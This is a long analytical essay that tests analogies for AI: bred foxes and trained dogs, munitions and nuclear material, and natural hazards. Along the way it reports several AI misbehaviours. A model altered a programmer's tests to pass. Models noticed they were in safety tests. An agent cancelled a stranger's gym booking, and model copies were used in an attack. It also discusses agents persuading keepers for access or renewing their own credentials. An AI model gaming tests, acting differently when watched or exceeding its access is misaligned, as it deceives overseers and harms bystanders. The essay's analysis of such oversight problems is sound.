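A long experiment with silver foxes in Siberia shows what breeding can do without any training. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in 1959 with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. He chose the parents of each generation only for tameness towards people. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and led it after his death, describes the procedure in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

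Every month, starting when a fox pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to other pups instead. At seven or eight months, the team graded each fox. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with petting, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the late 1990s, only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females became parents.

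Nobody trained the foxes, and they met people only briefly, so that any lasting change would come from their genes. The team also moved newborn pups and even embryos between mothers with different temperaments. From this work they estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to an experimenter. A standard formula in animal breeding turns that figure into a rough pace of change:

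gain in the next generation = heritability × (parents' average − population average)

If the chosen parents score 10 points above average for tameness, their pups should score about 3.5 points above average. The next round of selection starts from that higher level.

In the sixth generation, Trut's team had to add a new top class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked experimenters like dogs. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, an account by the experiment's leader, reports that 2% of the foxes in that generation were elite. Trut reports that the elite made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

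The foxes' bodies changed as well. Ordinary fox pups first show fear at six weeks old, but the selected pups didn't show it until nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, their resting level of stress hormones was little more than half that of a comparison group. But Belyaev's selection for friendliness to people didn't make the foxes friendly to each other. When experimenters tested them in groups, the foxes snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention.

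### What the critics dispute

Trut herself said that the founding foxes were already tamer than their wild relatives, although Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, writes that the team started from what amounted to wild foxes. Later research supports Trut. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the founders' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Farmers there struggled at first because most captive foxes wouldn't breed and females often ate their young. They succeeded in the 1880s by giving the foxes large enclosures with hollow logs, and then bred them for decades. A 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one of these foxes. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to Russia.

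The main dispute is about appearance. Some of Belyaev's foxes had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, which are all common in domestic animals. He thought selection for tameness had produced these traits as a side effect, and biologists call them the domestication syndrome. Lord and colleagues found that several of the traits had already existed in foxes in Canada. Floppy ears were hardly more common in the selected foxes (0.23%) than in unselected ones (0.17%). White patches were much more common in the selected foxes (12%) than in unselected ones (1%), but a difference of that size can arise by chance in such small populations.

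Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that these critics' criteria were too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson responded in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the one trait all domestic animals share, because it is part of the definition of "domesticated". *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) proposes a different cause.

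The critics accept that the selected foxes behave differently for inherited reasons, which is the most important result for a comparison with AI. But the starting point also matters, because Belyaev strengthened a friendliness the foxes already had, which is easier than creating it. His institute also tried to domesticate wild river otters, but only eight of the 50 it caught contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues report that the institute gave up. Supporters cite rats as a success, and *The domestication of the larynx* calls them wild-caught, but Lord and colleagues say those rats had lived close to people. The failure with otters weakens the argument that dogs show people can domesticate any animal they like.

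### Is training more like breeding or taming?

Developers train a model by making many small adjustments to its weights so that better output becomes more likely. This resembles taming because developers usually work on one model at a time, and it changes through its own experience. But a tame lion's cubs don't inherit its training, whereas every copy of a model has all the training of the original. Developers also do something closer to breeding when they train several candidate versions, test them, and build the next version on the one that behaved best.

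It matters in practice whether good behaviour lasts when nobody is maintaining it. In the foxes bred for tameness, it seems likely to last, because they were friendly before they were a month old, without training, and their hormones had changed too. A model's good behaviour is often easier to remove than a dog's domestication, because anyone with the weights can quickly retrain the model.

Domestication usually changes how readily an animal does something but leaves the basic behaviour intact, according to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur animals. Red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, became calmer when researchers bred them for reduced fear of people, but they still wanted to perch and bathe in dust. Likewise, a model that has learned to refuse to write malicious software may still be able to write it.

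In other ways neither process is a good match. An untrained model is a file of random numbers, with no wild ancestor, hunger or territory. It is first trained on human writing, which includes both kindness and cruelty. A model can also learn from that writing what a safety test is, and some models have written during a test that they seemed to be in one. A fox can't know that the hand in its cage is a test, so its reaction is better evidence of its temperament than a model's polite answer is of the model's.

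### The dog on the Seine

A well-bred and well-trained animal can still do harm if people reward it for the wrong thing. In May 1908 the "News Items" column of the *Colonist*, a New Zealand newspaper, described a Newfoundland dog that the Paris police had posted beside the Seine. The dog pulled a child out of the river, and the child's father rewarded it with a steak. Two days later it rescued another child and got more steak. Soon it was rescuing at least one child a day, and the police were looking for someone they thought was throwing children into the water. They found that the dog itself was knocking the children in, and they removed it from duty.

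The story is probably untrue. The column names only the police chief, and the same plot had circulated for more than twenty years. In *Another Dog Story*, an 1885 newspaper item credited to a correspondent of the *Spectator*, a Newfoundland rescues a boy from Lake Ontario, and children reward it with cakes and sweets. The next afternoon they only pat it, so the dog pushes another child off the pier and brings him out. The item places this near Kingston, New York, although the Kingston on Lake Ontario is in Canada. Even if the story is untrue, it illustrates reward hacking well.

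The dog's reward depends on two quantities:

steaks = children in the water × share of them rescued

The police want fewer children to drown. As long as the dog can't affect how many children fall in, it can earn more steak only by rescuing a larger share of them, so the reward encourages what the police want. Once the dog can push children in, it has an easier way to earn steak, and the same reward puts them in danger.

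AI developers face this problem because they can rarely measure directly what they want. A company that wants good code may score a model by whether the code passes its tests. Training then reinforces whatever raised the score, whether a proper fix or, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a change to the tests. The model doesn't have to be hostile or understand that its designers would object. The former animal trainer describes a different mistake, accidental reinforcement. If an oven buzzer sounds every time the trainer says "sit", the dog may learn to sit for the buzzer. In that case the reward is right but the dog associates it with the wrong signal, whereas in reward hacking the reward itself is wrong.

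The obvious fixes also have problems. If the police gave the dog steak for every day without an accident, it would have no reason to jump in when a child did fall. If they punished it whenever they saw it push a child, it might learn to push only when nobody was looking. It would work better to tie the dog up until someone shouts for help, or to find out how each child ended up in the river before rewarding the dog. For an AI agent, the equivalents are limiting what it can reach and checking how it got a result as well as the result itself. The police became suspicious only because the number of accidents was implausibly high, and they might never have noticed a dog that pushed in one child a month.

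### Lion cub or golden retriever?

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The young animal may be cute and charming, but however well its keepers raise it, it could tear off someone's face as an adult. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, compared AI to a tiger cub in a speech in Shanghai in July 2025. He said the owner has to either make sure the cub will never want to kill anyone or get rid of it, and that nobody is going to get rid of AI.

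Barnett asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows how a friendly-looking AI could turn out badly, but sees no reason to think this is likely. He expects AI systems to be constantly inspected and selected, which would be close to domestication. One of his critics defended the chimpanzee as a warning to people who assume that an AI will turn out moral if its makers treat it well, as a well-treated child might. Barnett replied that appearances can deceive, but that he saw no particular evidence that they do in this case.

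Good behaviour while a system is still weak does little to settle the matter, because both sides expect it. Suppose someone has to guess an animal's species from reports of its behaviour alone, and that 95% of retriever puppies and 90% of hand-raised lion cubs are friendly. If the two species seemed equally likely beforehand, a report of friendliness raises the chance of a retriever from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

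The same problem arises with the foxes, because a tester looking for fear in five-week-old pups would have found none in either the ordinary foxes or the selected ones. Useful evidence has to come from situations where a lion and a retriever would behave differently.

| What to examine | Closer to a lion cub | Closer to a golden retriever |
|---|---|---|
| More capable versions with similar training | Serious misbehaviour grows with ability | It stays rare or declines |
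| Behaviour when the system has no sign that anyone is watching | Worse than in tests | Much the same |
| A new job with wider access | Earlier restraint breaks down | Restraint carries over |
| The model's internal workings | Training has covered up harmful tendencies | Training has weakened them |

The comparison between versions is probably the most useful, because it is the closest to watching the animal grow up. But developers have to keep the rest of the training similar, or they can't tell whether a change in ability or in training method caused the difference. Looking inside the model would be the counterpart of measuring the foxes' hormones, but it is harder because researchers can't yet read most of what the weights contain.

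Some of the misbehaviour seen so far fits neither animal well. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking was trying to please its user, and as far as anyone can tell, so was the model that altered a programmer's tests. Both cases look more like the dog on the Seine, which was friendly to whoever had the steak and dangerous to everyone else on the bank, than like a wild animal whose nature comes out with age. Developers may miss this kind of misbehaviour if they watch for hostility, as they would with a lion, or if they are so confident of having a retriever that they don't watch at all.

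### Known limits, slow breeding and capture

Dog owners may not know what their dog will do next, but they know roughly what it can do, and a fence that holds this year's spaniels will hold next year's. AI developers, by contrast, release new versions of a model every few months, and a new version may find a way past a barrier that stopped the last one. Trut's foxes needed a year for each generation, so their keepers had time to adjust.

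In one respect, though, a model is easier to study than an animal. Testers can put identical copies through the same situation a thousand times, while a breeder can never test the same puppy twice in the same state. The drawback is that a flaw in one copy is present in all of them, whereas one spaniel biting someone is little evidence that another will.

Animals also multiply more slowly than AI models can be copied. Foxes usually breed once a year and have four or five pups, and fur farmers tried for decades, without success, to make them breed more often. A pair with a litter of five becomes seven foxes after a year. If a model's file takes ten minutes to copy, and the original and every copy are copied again each time, one file becomes 64 in an hour. The available hardware limits how many copies can run, but they don't need time to mature.

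A stray dog is in one place, so a warden can usually catch it. Several of the tame foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time, and all of them came back. An AI agent can work on many computers at once, and removing one copy leaves the others running. The provider of a hosted model can withdraw every copy on its own machines at once, which no breeder can do with animals, but people have to find the copies of an open-weight model one by one. Removing the copies doesn't undo harm they have already caused, just as catching a dog doesn't undo a bite.

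Perhaps the biggest difference between an AI agent and an animal is language. An agent can ask its keepers for more access, invent a good reason or offer something in return, none of which a tiger can do. Controls on an AI system therefore have to hold even if it persuades a keeper, for example by requiring two people to approve any new access. Language also helps the keepers, because they can tell an agent not to touch the payroll files and it will usually comply.

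### People as the pets

Some people reverse the comparison and cast humans as the pets. In 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that intelligent machines might keep people as family pets, and that the thought had made him decide to treat his own dog well. In 2016 Elon Musk said he didn't love the idea of being a house cat, and proposed connecting human brains to computers so that people could keep up with AI.

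Wozniak's version gives all the control to the machines, even though it sounds comfortable. A pet can have a pleasant life for as long as its owner wants it to, but it has no say in where it lives or whether it has young. People have also bred pets to suit themselves, as the foxes show. Trut reports that her institute used to cover most of its expenses by selling the pelts of the foxes it culled from the breeding herd.

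## AI as a munition or a dangerous material

States control explosives mainly by deciding who may have them, because explosives, unlike pets, can't be bred or trained to behave safely. People who compare AI to a bomb or to enriched uranium usually want AI controlled similarly, with few holders and an official who checks each of them first.

### Munitions and dangerous materials

A munition, such as an artillery shell, is made to do harm, but it does nothing until someone fires it. The simplest way to control shells is to limit who may hold them, for example by supplying them to armies and not selling them in shops.

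A dangerous material is useful, but it does harm if it escapes or if the wrong person gets hold of it. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertilizer, but terrorists have made bombs from it, and in 2020 a badly stored stock exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. Governments want farmers to be able to keep using it, so they usually license people who buy or sell it and set rules for storage. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs work under graded safety levels for a similar reason. In many countries, people who keep very dangerous materials must pay for any harm the materials cause, even if they were careful.

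Software that steers a missile is part of a munition. A general-purpose model is more like fertilizer that can be made into explosives, since its ability to find flaws in a bank's software is useful to both the bank's engineers and a thief. Someone who calls such a model a weapon will probably think hardly anyone should have it, while someone who calls it a dangerous material may let many people have it on conditions. Either way, licensing officials mostly check whether the holder is honest and can keep it secure, which covers most of what can go wrong with explosives.

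### What makes nuclear control work

Nuclear weapons come up more often than any other munition in debates about AI, and control over them depends on the material inside. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3 to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Reaching that level takes a plant with many centrifuges, often thousands, which is expensive and hard to hide.

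The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites around the world, assumes that a state with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form might be able to make a bomb. Its inspectors weigh stocks, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. They also check each plant's books:

missing material = stock at the start + arrivals − departures − stock at the end

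If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 100 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 447 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Some of that may be measurement error or residue in the pipes, but the inspectors know how much to look for and where to start.

Nuclear inspections can't restrain a government that refuses to cooperate. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. But the expulsion was a warning. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

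### Chips, data centres and weights

AI has no raw material like uranium, but developers need advanced chips and large data centres to train a powerful model, which is then stored as a file of weights.

| Feature | Bomb-grade uranium | Advanced AI chips | Large data centres | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Scarce, because enrichment is slow and costly | A few factories make them | Limited by money and electricity | Scarce only until someone copies them |
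| Plant needed | Enrichment plant | Chip factory | The data centre is the plant | Data centre to train them, ordinary disk to copy them |
| Counting | By weight | One by one | One by one | A count misses secret copies |
| Inspection | Inspectors can sample it and detect its radiation | Easy to hide in small numbers | Easy to find, hard to tell what they compute | Nothing to see from outside |

Training is the stage most like enrichment. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 calculations, a figure that US regulators chose in 2025 as the mark of the most advanced models. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, might manage about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. The job then takes

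10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds in a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A government can find a site of that size by its electricity use, and can ask the chip makers who bought the chips. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips, and copying the file takes none.

The inspectors' bookkeeping can't detect the theft of weights by copying, because the company still has its file at the end of the year and the missing amount is zero. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares the risks of AI to those of nuclear technology, but notes that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas models spread easily once someone releases the weights. Makrehchi doubts that treaties can keep up.

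Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can keep its 25 kg figure for decades. A limit on computing power goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a job that required 29,000 chips would require only about 900 five years later. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more people with no interest in anything dangerous.

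### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

The best guide to this debate is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover the years when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Others cover deterrence between rival states, treaties and inspectors, or safety rules for nuclear power stations.

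Many of the proposals borrow from nuclear policy. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested an international body for very powerful AI, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. "Chips for Peace", a plan modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have member states regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and jointly deny non-members key supplies such as chips. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, a state might not try to dominate the world with superhuman AI because it would expect rivals to sabotage its data centres.

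Other works draw warnings from nuclear history. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as that project's, an AI developer's key ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. China would probably raise the same objection to a plan that froze the present ranking of AI powers.

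Critics of the comparison point out that AI is useful across the whole economy and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the bomb. Software would be much harder for inspectors to monitor than uranium, and it changes faster than international bodies can write rules. States also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event like Hiroshima has settled the matter. Even the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

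Hatz accepts these differences but thinks critics overlook that researchers use the comparison to describe rivalry between states, to identify policies that won't work, and to make ambitious plans respectable by pointing to similar ones that statesmen once took seriously. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify copying a nuclear control directly. If the comparison is instructive even where it doesn't fit, it can't show that a particular control will work. Several of the reviewed works conclude that governments should control chips, though they concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that a release of model weights could undermine the whole effort.

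### Encryption as a munition

The United States has treated software as a weapon before. Until the end of 1996, it kept most encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, on the same export list as tanks and missiles. American companies could generally get permission to sell it abroad only if the keys were short, often 40 bits long.

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 the export version of the Netscape browser used 40-bit keys, and a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from it in eight days by trying keys on more than a hundred computers. The version for American customers used 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as much work to break this way.

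Stronger encryption spread abroad anyway. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed source code, but not of a disk containing the same code. Zimmermann's supporters later printed PGP's source code as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into working software.

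The policy failed partly because copying cost almost nothing, and partly because the mathematics was public and foreign programmers could write their own versions. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and ordinary people needed strong encryption to shop online. The government moved most encryption to a civilian export list at the end of 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. Software continued to support the weak keys after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using them.

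The weights of a hosted model are easier to protect than PGP was. A good programmer could write encryption software at home from published papers, but nobody can produce the weights of an advanced model without training one. A company can also keep the weights on its own machines, whereas encryption software has to run on its users' machines to be useful. Once weights are public, though, classifying them as a munition won't undo the release, and an export ban would mostly burden people who obey it.

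### Export controls on weights

The first US export controls on model weights came in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the office that licenses sensitive exports, announced that companies would need permission to send certain weights to a broad set of countries. A model fell under the rule if it met three conditions:

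- its training had taken at least 10^26 calculations
- its weights were not publicly available
- it was more powerful than the best open-weight model

Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move such weights without a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo.

The second condition avoids the mistake made with encryption, because there is little point in licensing a file that anyone can download. But it leaves out the models whose spread is hardest to reverse. The third condition narrows the rule over time. Whenever someone releases a better open-weight model, the rule stops covering all less capable closed models, so a foreign company could loosen American export rules by publishing its own weights.

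The controls never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The bureau formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

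The new rule deletes the export category for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It extends the controls on chips instead. A company in China that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. Exporters therefore now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre they know will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

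"A lot" means more than 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about ten years to complete 10^26 calculations, so the limit applies to data centres much smaller than those that train the most advanced models. It has no effect on a model that a Chinese company has already trained or on a stolen file.

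### Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also treat its own model as a dangerous material. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

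The controls on Mythos Preview were stricter than an explosives licence in one way. A licensed quarry takes its explosives away, but Mythos Preview was a hosted model, so Anthropic kept the weights and could cut off any of the organizations using it. Coded locks on nuclear weapons provide similar control by stopping soldiers who have a bomb from arming it without authorization. Someone would soon defeat a lock like that on an open-weight model.

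A restricted release mainly gives the chosen organizations a head start, and its value depends on how long it lasts and how they use it. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, so they may have gained less than the model's ability to exploit flaws suggested. On June 9, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

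The US government has since taken a larger part in these decisions. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an order asking companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess the most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme was voluntary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). By July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, although a White House official denied that it approved releases. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to the same CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

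*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A quarry owner who wants explosives can read the conditions for a licence and appeal against a refusal. Without published conditions, a company that loses access to a model can't tell whether officials thought it careless or preferred a competitor.

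### Distillation

Locking up the weights doesn't fully contain what a model can do, because its answers carry some of the same ability. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. Each round of training adjusts the weaker model's weights to raise

P(the strong model's answer | the question)

After training on enough examples of a stronger model's answers, a weaker model answers new questions more as the stronger one would. The two models still have different weights and may have different designs, so nobody has stolen a file. This is like a nuclear power station's customer using its electricity to make fuel for another station.

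On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

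Even if distillation is only one factor, guards and encrypted disks don't prevent it. The provider has to detect it among ordinary requests, for example by looking for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions. A distiller can spread the questions over more accounts, and a provider that blocks accounts too readily will lose honest customers. Restricting release to a few dozen known organizations helps, because they are easier to watch than millions of subscribers. But a company that earns its money by selling access to its models can't restrict all of them this way.

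### Crootof's four categories

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that the munition comparison partly fails even for AI systems that are weapons, where it ought to work best. She defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets on its own, using the information it gathers and the constraints its programmers set. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli aircraft that looks for enemy radar and destroys it. Crootof tries to fit such systems into four legal categories and finds that none fits.

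The first comparison is to a weapon. The law of war requires states to review a new weapon before they use it, which assumes that the weapon won't change afterwards. A system that learns in the field may become quite different from the one the lawyers approved. There is also a gap in responsibility, because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. If the system unexpectedly destroys a hospital, its commander has probably not committed a war crime.

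A **combatant** can behave well or badly, so the law relies on training and punishment. Military training depends on recruits already having common sense and some basic morality, which software may lack, and the threat of prison doesn't deter a program. Commanders must prevent or punish their soldiers' crimes, but they can't punish a machine, and Crootof thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders for something they could not foresee.

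**Child soldiers**, like autonomous weapons, act for themselves without being fully responsible. But the law bans using child soldiers because children need protection, and machines don't. The ban also settles who is to blame, since a commander commits a crime just by using children. No such ban exists for autonomous weapons, so using them is not in itself a crime.

Crootof considers an **animal combatant** the closest match in many ways, because it is trainable and unpredictable and can't commit a crime. But there is almost no law on animal combatants to borrow. The only mention of animals in war that she finds in the treaties is a ban on attaching booby traps to them or their carcasses. Her best example also shows how training can go wrong. In the Second World War, the Soviet army taught dogs to carry explosives under tanks, but trained them with its own diesel tanks. On the battlefield,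 the dogs ran towards the familiar smell instead of towards the German tanks, which used petrol.

Crootof adds that the last three categories exaggerate the machine's independence. An operator can switch it to a mode that needs human approval or rewrite its program, and an enemy may be able to hack it. She notes that people on both sides of the debate over banning such weapons change categories when it suits them. Supporters of a ban compare the machines to soldiers to argue that they can't obey the law, then to weapons to argue that a ban is possible. Crootof calls for new law. In *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a shorter version of her argument published in Just Security, she suggests a separate treaty for unconventional fighters.

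A more recent article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends the existing law against calls for a ban. It argues that the duty to tell soldiers from civilians applies to how commanders use weapons more than to the weapons themselves. A weapon that recognizes tanks by radar might mistake a bulldozer for one, so a commander may have to keep it away from a building site but could use it lawfully in an empty desert. This seems right for machines whose mistakes people can foresee, but it helps less with a system that learns during use, which was the case that worried Crootof.

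### Landmines

People have long used landmines, which act with no operator present. A soldier buries one and leaves, and months later it explodes under whoever steps on it. Crootof doesn't count an ordinary mine as autonomous, because it responds to a fixed trigger and doesn't select its targets.

Landmines can stay active long after the people who placed them have stopped keeping track of them. Armies lose their maps, and after the war farmers and children walk into the minefields. Most states have joined a 1997 treaty that bans mines designed to injure people. An older agreement, revised in 1996, instead limits how long mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can stay active. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

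The same precaution would suit AI agents. A company can give an agent passwords that expire after a day and rented computers that shut down unless someone renews them. If the employee who started the agent goes on holiday or leaves the company, the agent loses its access even if nobody remembers it is running. The precaution is weaker against an agent that can renew its own passwords, so only a person should have permission to renew them.

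### Choosing, copying and using up

Gunners choose a shell's target and use tables to work out where it will probably land. If it hits the wrong house, investigators can ask who aimed it and whether it was faulty. An AI agent with a goal may itself choose which systems to act on, as the one that cancelled a stranger's gym booking did. Licensing doesn't solve this problem, because an honest and careful licence holder can start an agent that does harm nobody intended. The comparison works better for misuse, such as when someone asks an AI for help with a cyberattack, because that person chooses the target.

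Copying causes a different problem. Suppose 50 organizations hold the same weights, and each has a 1% chance of losing them to a thief in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If the organizations held equal stocks of shells and the thief took everything from whichever one failed, an average of 1% of the shells would be stolen each year. With weights, a single theft gives the thief the whole model and the ability to copy it. Secure storage therefore matters more for weights than for shells, but only until the first leak. Hosting the model keeps the weights in one place, although others can still copy some of its abilities through distillation.

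An army that fires all its shells has to wait for more, but an AI agent can finish one harmful task and start another straight away at little extra cost, so its attack won't end for lack of ammunition. However, the provider of a hosted model can stop an agent halfway through a task if someone is watching, which a gunner can't do with a shell in flight.

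## AI as a tornado or other natural hazard

People who compare AI to a tornado, a flood or a tsunami often mean that it could cause destruction without anyone aiming it, unlike a shell, which someone has to fire. If AI can be destructive without wanting anything, people can prepare for the danger without first settling whether it has a mind.

### Danger without intent

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

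1. Some things do great harm without wanting anything.
2. The danger from such a thing depends on how often it occurs, how strong it is and what lies in its path.
3. AI agents could do great harm whether or not they want anything.
4. So people should judge the danger from AI agents, and prepare for it, without waiting for an answer about their minds.

In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (2026), the technology writer Azeem Azhar argues that the risk from AI models doesn't depend on whether they have agency, volition, consciousness or moral standing. He discusses the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 1,200 running copies of an OpenAI model. The harm was limited, but he treats the attack as a proof of concept and expects the same ability to cost a tenth as much within a year or two. His own comparison is to a 1988 computer worm, which, like a storm, had no wishes.

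In a conversation with Phillips for the *Spectator*, Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the first premise much further. He imagines very capable machines that build more and more computers, and fusion plants to power them, until the waste heat eventually boils the oceans. People die even though the machines never set out to kill them. The premise that side effects kill people does not depend on any step of this story.

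Some of the strongest critics of talk about rogue AI also accept the conclusion. Archer and Suhendra argue that language models can't go rogue, yet they subtitled their essay "But they still pose risks."

The argument works well against the view that software must be harmless because it feels nothing. But it shows only that we can ignore consciousness, and Azhar's list also includes agency. A tornado has no aims, whereas a coding agent pursues a result much as a guided missile does, and anyone it could harm needs to know that. An article in UnHerd (2026) separates the two better, arguing that current AI has a capacity for agency but not for consciousness, since a system given a simple task seems to use its initiative with no regard for laws or morals.

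### Forecast, warn, shelter, insure

Nobody can steer a tornado, so people forecast it, warn those in its path, build shelters and insure their houses. People can prepare for AI in similar ways. Researchers can estimate how soon AI agents will be able to break into a given kind of system. A company that detects an attack can alert others. A hospital can keep paper records and offline backups to continue treating patients when its computers fail.

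This advice also assumes that people can't steer AI either, which nothing in the argument so far supports. People can steer a car even though it has no mind. OpenAI can retrain a model, limit what it connects to or switch it off, so it would be odd for OpenAI to respond to its own agents mainly by preparing for the damage they might cause. But the hospital has no control over an agent that a stranger runs on a downloaded model, so for the hospital an attack is much like weather. The comparison is therefore more useful to people whom AI systems might harm than to the people who build and run them.

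Warnings may be more useful against software attacks than against tornadoes. When evaluators asked US officials to measure the economic losses that tornado warnings prevent, the officials replied that most of the loss is damage to buildings, which warnings cannot prevent. A company warned of a software attack can protect its property by cancelling its passwords and disconnecting its servers within minutes.

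Insurance is harder to transfer, because it works best when losses fall on different customers at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a loss this year. It expects 100 claims. If the losses are independent, the typical deviation from that number is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

so the insurer can be fairly sure of paying between 70 and 130 claims. Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same AI agent, and the 1% is the chance that one flaw in it harms them all. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the insurer will face none in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. Tornado insurers have a milder form of this problem because tornadoes come in outbreaks, and they deal with it by covering houses in many states. An insurer of AI risks could have customers on every continent and find that they all use the same model.

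### How well forecasters predict tornadoes

Scientists don't fully understand how tornadoes form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), but they have decades of records. The United States has reported about 1,200 tornadoes a year since the 1950s. Forecasters issue outlooks for severe weather three days ahead. When conditions look favourable for tornadoes, they put a group of counties under a tornado watch, aiming for at least two hours before the first one. They issue a warning, for a much smaller area, only when someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one.

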